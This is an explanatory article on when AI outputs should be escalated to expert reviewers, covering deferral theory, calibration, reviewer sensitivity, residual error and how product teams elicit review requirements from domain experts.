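# Expert review of AI outputs: eliciting requirements, validating with experts and designing escalation

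## Theory: when to pass a case to an expert, and what review can catch

Many AI products put their output in front of a doctor, lawyer, claims reviewer or other qualified professional, who approves, corrects or rejects it. These expert-facing products rely on that person to catch the AI's errors, but the review can shrink to a signature on whatever the AI produced. An expert's time costs money and an AI's mistakes usually cost more, so a product team has to decide which outputs an expert looks at. The decision has a simple form if one treats it as a comparison of expected costs. Take a single case. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer that takes effect, r the cost of a review, and e the probability that the expert gets this case wrong. Letting the AI's answer through costs (1 − p) × C on average. Escalation, meaning that the case goes to the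 expert, costs r + e × C. The team should therefore escalate when

(1 − p) × C > r + e × C

which is the same as p < 1 − e − r/C.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $5. If the expert never errs, the team should escalate every case on which the AI is less than 95% likely to be right. If the expert errs on 3% of such cases, the threshold drops to 92%, and if the expert errs on 20%, it drops to 75%. Most of the theory concerns how to estimate the AI's chance of being right, and whether the review cost and the expert's error rate stay constant. The theory is weakest on the expert's error rate, even though that rate is what distinguishes a real check from a signature.

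### From the reject option to learning to defer

C. K. Chow of IBM dealt with a simpler version in 1970, in a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In Chow's version, a pattern recognition system such as a page reader either names a pattern or rejects it for a rescan or inspection by hand. Every reject has the same cost, and Chow did not consider whether the inspector got it right, so e drops out. The rule is to reject a pattern whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a reject relative to the cost of an error. Chow had already shown that no other rule rejects fewer patterns at the same error rate. The 1970 paper works out the tradeoff between errors and rejects under this rule.

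Each further error avoided takes more reviews than the last. In Chow's example, two equally common classes have measurements that follow bell curves, with means two standard deviations apart. Without a reject option, the machine errs on 15.9% of patterns. By Chow's formulas, rejecting the most doubtful third brings errors down to 4.5% of all patterns, rejecting 52% brings them to 1.8%, and rejecting 67% brings them to 0.7%. The first step takes about three rejects per error avoided and the last takes nearly fourteen. Chow also proved that the slope of the curve of errors against rejects equals t at any point, so avoiding the next error takes 1/t rejects. When t is 5%, that is twenty reviews, which at $5 each cost $100, the same as the error. Lowering t further to send more cases to review would lose money.

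Learning to defer added the person who receives the rejected cases to the model, by training an AI and its escalation rule with a particular expert in mind. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the 2017 paper showed that taking account of the expert's strengths and biases can improve both accuracy and fairness over a rule that ignores them. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. It trains two functions together: a classifier that answers and a "rejector" that chooses who answers. Training aims to minimise the AI's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases passed on. The best possible rejector passes a case on when the expert is at least as likely as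 the classifier to be right on it. Adding a fee for each consultation gives the inequality at the head of this section.

It follows that the AI should sometimes keep a case it is unsure about, because the expert would do worse, and that the AI need not be good at everything. Chow's rule gives neither result. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy example with two groups of cases, in which the expert classifies the larger group perfectly and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Trained on its own, the classifier is fitted to both groups and separates the classes in neither. Trained together with the rejector, it fits the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. The expert may also know things that the model has no access to, and this advantage has to be inferred from the expert's record during training.

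That record is the practical obstacle, because someone has to collect cases with a known right answer, along with the expert's own answer to each. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that deferral rules can be trained with substantially fewer queries to experts and still perform well.

A more serious difficulty for product builders is that learning to defer assumes the expert decides alone. In most expert-facing products, the expert reads the AI's draft and approves or changes it, which Mozannar and Sontag describe as the reverse of their setting. If the draft sways the expert, e is higher for a reviewed draft than for a case decided from scratch, and it is highest when the draft is wrong, which is when it matters. A team that measures e with experts working unaided and uses that number in the rule will escalate to people who are less reliable than it thinks.

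### Queues and tired experts

Neither r nor e stays constant over a working day. A review that costs $5 when the expert is idle costs more when forty cases are waiting, because it makes every later case wait longer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this delay in its deferral rule for a language model backed by a pool of experts. The system defers a case when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the review cost plus the expected rise in future costs from adding one more case to the queue. The accuracy threshold therefore changes with the backlog, and an answer that would be reviewed when the queue is short may not be when it is long. In the simplest version, the experts clear at most one case per round, and the cost of emptying a queue grows with roughly the square of its length, so the tenth case in line adds ten times as much waiting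 cost as the first.

This is economically correct but a little alarming as a safety policy, because under load the system lets through answers that it would have held back on a quiet day, and nobody downstream can see the difference. The model also assumes that experts always give the right answer, so it ignores the possibility that reviews get worse when the queue is long.

Two other papers address that possibility. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulate experts whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with the number of cases handled. One of their example curves starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. Each case adds to the expert's fatigue, so escalating a marginal case early in the session can make the expert less accurate on a harder one later. Mou and colleagues assume no particular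 curve. Their rule estimates the expert's current reliability from the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers.

The experts in both papers are simulated, but there is some evidence of drift in real people. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also examined records from people who labelled small photographs for a public dataset. Nine annotators who had passed the official attention checks still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions, so passing such checks does not rule out a decline in accuracy.

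Experts' availability varies too. Dang (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, models clinicians who are present only during their shifts. But as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes, most deferral rules still come from a fixed set of past data, so they will not reflect a change of staff.

### Why confidence has to mean something

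Everything so far assumes that p is known. In practice the team has a confidence score, which works in the rule only if it is calibrated: about 90% of the answers marked 90% should be right. Suppose a model reports 95% on cases where it is right 85% of the time. With the $100 error and the $5 review, each of these cases carries an expected loss of $15, but the rule accepts the answer without review to save $5. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the general point. If the expert makes no errors, the best threshold is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. Overstating the model's chance of being right by ten points has the same effect as lowering that threshold by ten points, and expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule stops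 being optimal once the probability estimates contain errors.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how language models themselves decide whether to escalate. They gave eight models cases from records of human decisions, including hotel bookings, loan applications and Wikipedia comments. They told the model how accurate a simple prediction would be for cases of that kind, and the model then had to act on its own answer or escalate. They then estimated the stated accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B the fitted figure was above 100%, so on average that model escalated most cases at any stated accuracy. Model size did not predict the threshold. When the researchers withheld the accuracy statement and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the estimate was too high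 in 201 of 304 comparisons.

Telling models the costs helped some of them. When an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the right threshold is 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without the cost information, 64% with it, and 79% when it could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both aids. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations brought it to nearly 100%, even on a kind of decision absent from its training. But the fine-tuned model relies on an accuracy figure in the prompt, which it uses to do the multiplication. Without that figure, it made up accuracy estimates and fell to about 84%, so someone still has to supply the accuracy, p. The eight models tested are also well behind the current frontier, so current models will have different scores. The need to measure willingness to escalate for each model and each task should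 still apply.

Calibration is also not enough for choosing which cases to pass to an expert. A model that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose between cases. A team also needs discrimination, meaning lower scores on the answers that are wrong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that the usual recalibration methods cannot improve discrimination, because they stretch or shift the scores without changing their order. These methods only make a threshold meaningful, by matching scores to actual accuracy. Shen tested eleven small open models on multiple-choice questions. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance.

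The usual picture of discrimination is the risk–coverage curve. Coverage, on the horizontal axis, is the share of cases the AI answers without a person. Risk, on the vertical axis, is the error rate among those cases. At the right-hand edge the AI answers everything, and risk equals its overall error rate. Moving left, the system gives up the least confident cases first. If confidence carries information, the curve falls. If it carries none, the curve stays flat, and each escalation shrinks the workload of the AI without making its remaining answers any safer. To use the curve, a team draws a horizontal line at the error rate it can tolerate and reads off the largest coverage at which the curve lies under the line. (A team with enough labelled cases can do this with raw scores, and then it does not need calibration to set the threshold.)

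One of Shen's results shows how modest the gains can be. Qwen2.5-14B got 21.5% of a set of deliberately misleading questions wrong. At the threshold Shen's procedure certified for a tolerated risk of 20%, the model answered 43.6% of the questions and got 14.2% of those wrong. More than half the questions went to people, and the error rate on the rest fell by a third. Of 22 combinations of model and task, only three had a threshold that could be certified at 20% risk, and none did at 10%. A threshold set on one task also failed to carry over to the other, so a threshold tuned on one type of document may not work for others.

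### Escalation recall and precision

Risk and coverage describe the cases the AI keeps. For reviewers, it is more natural to look at the cases passed on, which two ratios describe. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing an expert that the system passes to one, so errors go out unreviewed when recall is low. Escalation precision is the share of escalated cases that needed an expert. If it is low, experts spend much of their time confirming correct work.

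The Qwen2.5-14B result can be converted into escalation recall and precision if a wrong answer counts as a case needing an expert. The model got about 133 of the 617 test questions wrong. It kept 269 questions and got about 38 of those wrong, so the 348 it would have escalated contained about 95 errors. Escalation recall was therefore about 71% and precision about 27%, compared with 56% and 21.5% for choosing 348 questions at random. Escalating more cases raises recall even when the cases are chosen at random, so recall means little without the escalation rate.

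Here, a case needs an expert when the AI's output is wrong, which is the narrowest definition. A broader one could include correct outputs that still need a person. For example, the law may require a human signature on a correct refusal of an insurance claim, and a frightened patient may need to hear a correct answer from a person.

### What a reviewer can catch

Passing a wrong draft to an expert does not correct it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, splits the expert's performance into two parts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Call it a hit when the reviewer objects to a wrong draft and a false alarm when the reviewer objects to a right one. If H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, and Z the function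 that turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold for objecting: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong drafts from right ones, and a reviewer with zero sensitivity is guessing. The threshold, c, is how much evidence of error the reviewer requires before objecting, so a reviewer with a high c approves nearly every draft.

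The distinction between d′ and c matters because they respond to different remedies. Suppose a hurried reviewer catches 40% of wrong drafts and objects to 1% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about 1.3. A manager who sees the 40% might tell the reviewer to be more sceptical, but that would lower c without changing d′. At the same d′, catching 80% of the wrong drafts would mean objecting to about 11% of the right ones, which is more than a thousand needless objections in a pile of 9,600 right drafts. Catching 80% while still objecting to only 1% requires a d′ of about 3.2. Telling the reviewer to be more sceptical won't achieve that, but more time, better access to the source documents or better knowledge of the subject might.

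The arithmetic has an uncomfortable side. If 4% of drafts are wrong and a missed error costs the same as a spoiled draft, the hurried reviewer can minimise total errors by becoming slightly more lenient still, and catching only about 31%. From inside the job, signing nearly everything is close to the best policy available. (Rarity may also wear down attention itself, which is a separate effect and a matter for experiment.)

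An AI recommendation can change people's threshold without changing their sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme linked some of the words in a set of sixteen. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, a difference that a team comparing only accuracy would have missed. People with the exploration tools kept about the same threshold as people working alone, but took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people given recommendations.

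The experiment differs considerably from document review because the signal was a theme in a word puzzle, whereas a reviewer's signal is an error by the AI. Benk and Miller also say that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about the task than others. It is still unknown whether a tax lawyer's threshold moves in the same way.

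### Residual error: a worked example

Residual error means the errors left after review, including those the reviewer introduced. It depends on both which cases are chosen for review and which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an AI writes 10,000 drafts and 400 of them are wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every needless objection makes a correct draft wrong. All the figures here are invented.

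One team reviews all 10,000 drafts in a hurry. Its reviewers catch 40% of the 400 errors, or 160, and miss the other 240. They also introduce errors into 1% of the 9,600 correct drafts, which adds 96. That leaves 336 errors, 64 fewer than before the review.

Another team escalates 1,500 drafts that contain 280 of the errors, so its escalation recall is 70% and its precision is just under 19%. With the same total hours, reviewers can spend between six and seven times as long on each draft, and they catch 80% of the errors in the escalated drafts. They miss the other 56 and introduce errors into 12 of the 1,220 correct drafts they review. Another 120 errors go out without review, which brings the residual to about 188.

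Escalation wins comfortably on these assumptions. The assumptions do a lot of the work, though, and the order reverses when they change:

| What changes | Errors left, review of everything | Errors left, escalation of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 336 | 188 |
| Escalated drafts chosen at random, so they hold 60 errors | 336 | 366 |
| Reviewers of escalated drafts catch only 25% | 336 | 342 |
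| Reviewers of everything also catch 80% | 176 | 188 |
| Reviewers of everything catch 60%; escalated drafts hold 180 errors | 256 | 269 |
| Only 100 drafts are wrong; escalated drafts hold 70 of them | 159 | 58 |

With the other figures held fixed, escalation does worse than review of everything if its recall drops below about 24%, or if its reviewers catch fewer than about 27% of the errors they see. It also does worse if review of everything can catch 77% or more. Even with perfect reviewers, escalation leaves in the 120 errors outside the pile. Review of everything has no such limit, but nobody has the hours to do it well. The row with two changes is probably the most worrying, because neither change is extreme and a team could easily drift into both.

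In the last row, 100 of the 10,000 drafts are wrong, and hurried review of everything leaves 159 errors because the reviewers correct 40 drafts and spoil 99. The break-even point is about 244 wrong drafts, below which this kind of review makes the output worse. A review step that helped when the AI was mediocre can therefore become harmful as the AI improves, even if the review itself doesn't change. Escalation delays this by giving experts a set of drafts in which errors are common enough for review to help.

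Recall is the input a team will know least well. The team can calculate precision from its records of what experts did with escalated drafts, but those records don't include the errors that nobody escalated. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm has the same problem because it receives correct answers only for the cases it defers. If early luck makes a class of answers look reliable, the system stops deferring that class and gets no further data to correct the estimate. They therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. A product team can instead send experts a random sample of unescalated drafts, but the sample has to be large. In the example, 120 errors among 8,500 unescalated drafts is 1.4%, so a sample of 200 would turn up about three.

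### What the models leave out

In these models, an output is either right or wrong. That doesn't fit well with a discharge summary in which one of forty statements gives a wrong dose, or with a contract clause that two competent lawyers would draft differently. The models also need a true answer, which usually comes from people. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are never wrong, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju score the models against recorded human decisions, whatever their quality.

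Signal detection theory also leaves out authority. It treats an error as caught once the reviewer notices it, but in an organisation the reviewer also needs a way to stop the output and permission to use it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an overseer can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 but no working reject button cannot stop the errors they notice. The risks of deferral systems listed in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) include two that a single figure for residual error does not show: error rates that differ between groups of people, and unclear accountability when a model and a person share a decision.

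The largest omission is the loss of skill over years. In the fatigue models, the expert tires during a session and starts fresh at the next, but never forgets how to do the work. This kind of forgetting is central to Bainbridge's argument about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

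Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one, yet has to step in when something unusual is happening and more skill than normal is needed. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because it develops through using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge also noted that manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has no such preparation. The system also relied on skills that the first generation of monitors had learned by doing the work by hand, and the next generation could not be expected to have them.

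Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer has the job because it decides better than the operator. The operator then has no good basis for checking the computer's decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

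Not all of this applies to a doctor or lawyer reviewing drafts. The draft does not change during review, there is often no emergency, and each case requires at least a click, so the half-hour limit for watching a quiet dial does not apply directly. Bainbridge's paper was a short argument based mostly on evidence from process control and aviation, and she acknowledged that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The argument about practice applies much better. A product that drafts every routine letter removes the cases that juniors learn from and that keep seniors fluent, and escalation then sends them only the hard ones. Because d′ depends on the expert's work over the past few years, a successful product slowly lowers it.

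Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training. The equivalent for an expert-facing product would be to have the expert decide a steady share of ordinary cases without seeing an AI draft. Those cases would cost the full price of expert work, but they would give the team a current estimate of e for an expert working alone. If the AI also answered them, with its answers hidden from the expert, the team would get some evidence about the errors the AI never escalates.

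## Observation of product teams: how requirements are drawn from experts

The theory assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong and what a reviewer must see to recognise them. In a new product, nobody has written this down yet. Experts know much of it but can't simply recite it, and a team that asks them for a list will tend to get the textbook version. The review screen may then lack the evidence reviewers need to find an error. The result is nominal review, which formally takes place but has little chance of changing a wrong output, however conscientious the reviewers are.

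### Why experts cannot simply state what they know

The builders of expert systems ran into this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. These programs worked on narrow tasks using knowledge supplied by specialists, often as rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) counted acquiring that knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the MYCIN project, describes the practical side of acquiring it. MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. One of its rules concluded that a rod-shaped, gram-negative, anaerobic organism found in the blood was probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.9, if the doctor thought it had entered through the gut.

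Typing in a rule like this was easy. The hardest part came earlier, when the specialist had to work out the concepts and how they fitted together. The interviewer, called a knowledge engineer, knew far less medicine than the specialist, so specialists talked as they would to a novice, in a vocabulary that was probably inadequate for solving difficult problems.

The MYCIN team also had to qualify two of its assumptions. It had expected specialists to write each rule without looking at the others, but some needed to see similar rules first, largely because they found it hard to put a number on their certainty except by comparison. The team had also expected that specialists could ignore how the program combined its rules, but they sometimes had to understand this to write a good rule. The same difficulty has arisen with language models.

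The team made progress by working through cases. The specialist proposed a rule, and the knowledge engineer added it and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken. The two discussed any problems, and then the specialist tried new cases until the program made a mistake. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases caused no problems. The library of old cases was a forerunner of today's reference set, a fixed collection of cases with expert-agreed answers. A language model already contains most of the textbook knowledge, so a team using one doesn't have to enter it, but still has to find out what a specialist would object to.

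Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, offer an explanation of why expert knowledge is hard to elicit. Experts in the field rarely report comparing options. They recognise a situation as a familiar type, and from that they know the goal, the cues to watch and the usual response. In routine cases they do this so automatically that they have little to report. Asking them why can make this worse, because they may give reasons that had no part in the decision. Completely unfamiliar cases don't help either, because the expert is a novice there too. Klein and MacGregor concluded that elicitation should focus on cases between these extremes, unusual ones that the expert handled well because of experience.

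### The critical decision method

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989), in *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, turned this idea into an interview method by adapting a 1954 technique for studying critical incidents. The 1988 Army report describes the procedure, which researchers had already used with fire commanders, paramedics, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others.

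The interview starts with a hard past case, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. Cases that the expert got wrong are also useful. The expert tells the story from beginning to end with as little interruption as possible, which gives the interviewer an overall view and puts the expert at ease.

Next, the interviewer builds a timeline of what the expert noticed and did, often with a sketch map. Some moments matter because the expert's understanding of the situation changed, as when a fire commander realised that the fire was too advanced to put out and the building had to be evacuated. Others matter because the expert could have acted differently, whether or not they considered it at the time.

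The interviewer then returns to these moments and asks what the expert saw or heard, what they expected to happen next, and what information was missing. A fire commander might mention the colour of the smoke, which indicates how hot the fire is. Questions about similar past cases can bring out knowledge that no manual contains. One commander, for example, ordered a crowd to move back after recalling a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

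Finally, the interviewer asks how a less experienced person would have behaved and where mistakes would have been most likely. This is probably the most useful question for a product team, because the answers give it a first list of errors that a plausible draft could contain. An AI's mistakes may not resemble a novice's, so the team also has to show experts real outputs.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, shows how far the method can go beyond the textbook. Researchers interviewed 19 intensive care nurses at three hospitals, for up to two hours each, about necrotising enterocolitis. This infection destroys part of the bowel in newborn babies, mostly premature ones, and at the time killed 20–40% of those who developed it. The researchers asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse suspected the disease and was right (a hit, in signal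 detection theory), one in which the suspicion was wrong (a false alarm), and one in which the nurse missed the early signs or blamed something else (a miss). The interviews therefore covered both kinds of mistake as well as the successes.

Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. The nurses' accounts had much more structure, and showed that they had been using an escalation rule that wasn't in their textbooks. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, made a nurse suspicious and led them to look for others. Two or more early gut signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, usually led to a call to a doctor or the charge nurse, who runs the shift. Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, meant calling the doctor at once.

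Militello expected the 14 highly experienced nurses to assess babies differently from the five with one to three years in intensive care, but found few differences. Two years may be enough to learn the skill, in which case a team need not wait for its most senior expert to be available. Two people who independently coded a sample of the interviews agreed well about which signs were present (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less well about what the nurse did (0.50). The lower agreement about actions is a concern for anyone who wants to turn the accounts into an escalation rule.

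The method's main weakness is its reliance on memory. Klein and MacGregor warn that vivid and recent events come to mind more easily, so a dozen stories can reveal what experts look for, but the team needs records to learn how often each problem occurs. Each interview also describes only one person's practice. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026), a study of training for nursing students, addressed this by pairing the interviews with a Delphi study, in which a panel of sepsis specialists worked towards a consensus. The interviews supplied realistic decisions for simulated cases, and the panel decided what the course should contain and how to teach it.

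### Twelve weeks inside one team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team worked with experts in practice. For 12 weeks from June to August 2025, Szymanski joined three developers at a private US university, observing their work for 70.8 hours, attending daily meetings and reading their messages. The study also included interviews with the developers, the project's main sponsor and the experts. The team was building InstructAI, a chatbot that gives teaching advice to university staff. The team's experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre, who normally give such advice in private conversations.

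The first of the four practices the study identifies is finding workarounds for collecting expert data. The developers wanted examples of good consultations, both to train the model and to grade it. They first planned to record real consultations, but recording would have required consent, might have kept staff away and could have damaged the trust the service depended on. They then staged conversations with four participants, but the transcripts needed heavy editing and didn't read like exchanges with a chatbot. Finally, they built a simulator that played an instructor with a question, and experts typed their replies. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour and working when it suited them, produced more than 130 dialogues.

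Each change made the data easier to collect but less like a real consultation. To check that the simulator asked realistic questions, the team used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. A team member had written the criteria, and the judge rated the simulated instructors good to excellent.

The second practice was data augmentation. The developers decided that 130 dialogues were too few for training, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. They had no time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and looked only at the trained model's output. A mistake about how consultants reason could therefore have been repeated across the synthetic dialogues without any expert seeing it.

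For the third practice, the developers wrote grading criteria with experts. Their first draft, based on advice they found online, was too generic. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, who edited the draft, compared the LLM judge's scores with their own opinions and then tried the chatbot. The criteria became more descriptive, but the experts made only minor edits because they couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores. One of them asked for this kind of live feedback.

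The fourth practice combined grading by experts, developers and an LLM. Experts began by grading conversations themselves, reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score and a reason. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had given them a fair idea of how an expert would judge. They also adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, although its scores could still change when they added something to the prompt.

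At this stage, when nearly every output scored perfectly on a criterion, the developers took this as a sign that the criterion might not be important and tried another. That makes sense if the aim is to tell two models apart, but it would be dangerous in a setting such as a hospital. There, a criterion such as "never states the wrong dose" should get a perfect score almost every time, and the team still needs it to catch the rare output that fails.

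The experts also had difficulties. One could manage only two or three simulated conversations at a sitting before the questions became repetitive, and looked for unusual ones to stay interested. In the workshops, the LLM graded the chatbot and the experts were supposed to grade the LLM's criteria, but several struggled to keep the two apart and kept returning to what they wanted from the chatbot. This is the same difficulty seen with MYCIN, that people can't write good instructions for a mechanism they don't understand. Szymanski and colleagues call it limited AI literacy, but the format was surely partly to blame. One expert wanted to see the criteria beforehand, and the experts had only an hour and a half to learn an unfamiliar job and do it.

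Some experts also worried about ownership. One who had typed years of "tips and tricks" into the simulator remarked that the project was trying to take the expert's job. Others doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because staff often confide in them about problems that could harm their careers. The experts took part anyway, partly out of curiosity and partly because they trusted colleagues at their own university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company, so a company should expect more reluctance than this team met.

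The study covered one team in a low-stakes field, where an instructor who gets poor advice about a seminar can try something else next week. It also ended before deployment, so it can't show whether the criteria would have caught serious errors or how professionals would have checked the chatbot's advice in daily use. But the team took shortcuts because of confidentiality and the cost of experts' time. Confidentiality is usually stricter and experts' time more expensive in medicine and law, so similar shortcuts are probably at least as tempting there.

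### What other teams report

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, cover more ground in less depth. They interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, between February and May 2025. Fifteen described continuing work with domain experts, who acted as a reference point that the team could consult again and again. Twelve started with informal trials they called "vibe checks". Only one of the 19 worked on a healthcare product and one on a legal product, and none worked in finance, so on those fields the study offers individual accounts and no pattern.

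In both accounts, an overall score hides the detail that matters. The engineer on the healthcare product, which summarises clinical conversations, said that one wrong word can negate the rest of a report. The researcher on the legal product said that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is of little use in legal research, because an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and the click doesn't show which. When a reviewer overrides an output, meaning changes or rejects it, the product should therefore record what was wrong, so that the team learns what to fix as well as how many outputs failed.

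Even teams with plenty of feedback had trouble using it. Seventeen of the 19 participants described what van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One tester told a team that its chatbot was patronising, but the team could not tell whether the cause was the prompt, the persona or the length of the answers. Another participant had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly on groundedness, the degree to which documents support an answer, and nobody replied. The group had chosen groundedness because it was the measure people objected to least.

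A data scientist who worked on a marketing product described a way around this problem, borrowed from safety engineering. The team first lists the outcomes it must prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then turns each hazard into a constraint and each constraint into a requirement, and ties every test to a requirement. When a test fails, the team knows which requirement is broken. This is one person's account of a method they like, with no measurement of whether it led to a better product. The method does force the team to decide what a bad result means before the result arrives, which the groundedness team had failed to do.

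Both studies found teams relying on informal judgement, but they assess it differently. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that it is a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and deserves support. Their argument is reasonable when the person judging knows the field, but harder to accept when developers stand in for experts, as they did at the university.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a developer can miss. A scientist and a developer labelled the same answer about testing a microphone array. The developer wrote that it lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist also called it incomplete but identified a chronology error, because the answer had skipped the main initial test, which produced most of the lessons. A team with only the developer's label might ask the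 model for longer answers, which would not fix the problem.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up a list of 20 error patterns from 68 questions and answers, then tried it out with ten more scientists. The scientists noticed wrong and incomplete answers unaided, and the list appeared to help them find subtler fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked. Ten people is a small sample, but they were judging answers about papers they had written themselves, so they were about as well placed as any reviewer could be. Their knowledge of the subject was evidently not enough to catch these errors, so reviewers may also need to know what kinds of error to look for.

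There is even less evidence from finance. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) includes interviews with five practitioners in Korea, whose products ranged from banking chatbots to summaries of call-centre conversations. The group is too small, and drawn from too many industries, to show what is special about banking. None of these studies followed a product into daily use with professionals signing off its output, so they are better evidence of how teams set requirements than of whether the requirements worked.

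### A requirements table for one product

A team can turn the interview material into something it can build and test. Suppose a hospital wants an AI that reads a premature baby's chart and drafts a short assessment of the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, which the bedside nurse corrects or approves. The product is invented, but the signs and most of the routing come from Militello's nurses. A hospital would need its own clinicians to set current thresholds.

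Nurses can describe clinical errors but are unlikely to mention errors that come from the software. For those, the team can use the six risk categories in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026): factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. The framework is one author's synthesis of the literature and experience with one clinical research product, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of which risks matter most. The last column of the table gives each requirement a test, as the data scientist with the marketing product advised.

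| Requirement | What the team writes down | How the team tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision supported | Whether the nurse keeps watching the baby or calls a doctor or the charge nurse. The product gives no treatment advice. | Ask it for treatment advice and confirm that it declines. |
| Errors that must never pass | The draft omits a late sign that is in the chart. It reports a sign as normal when nobody has checked it. It contains another baby's data. | Run past charts that contain these traps, and run them again after every change of model or prompt. |
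| Evidence the reviewer needs on screen | Each sign with its time and a link to the chart entry; belly measurements plotted against the same baby's earlier ones; a list of signs nobody has checked; the nurse's own observations of colour, activity and general look. | Give nurses drafts with known errors and see whether they can find the evidence that exposes each one. |
| Last moment to reverse the decision | If the draft says to keep watching, the start of the next feed. If it says to call, the nurse can still add or correct information until the doctor acts. | Compare the time at which drafts appear with feeding times in the unit's records. |
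| Who may override | Any nurse may raise the level of concern and call. The nurse may lower it for early signs, with a reason. Only a doctor may lower it after a late sign. | Attempt every override from every type of account. |
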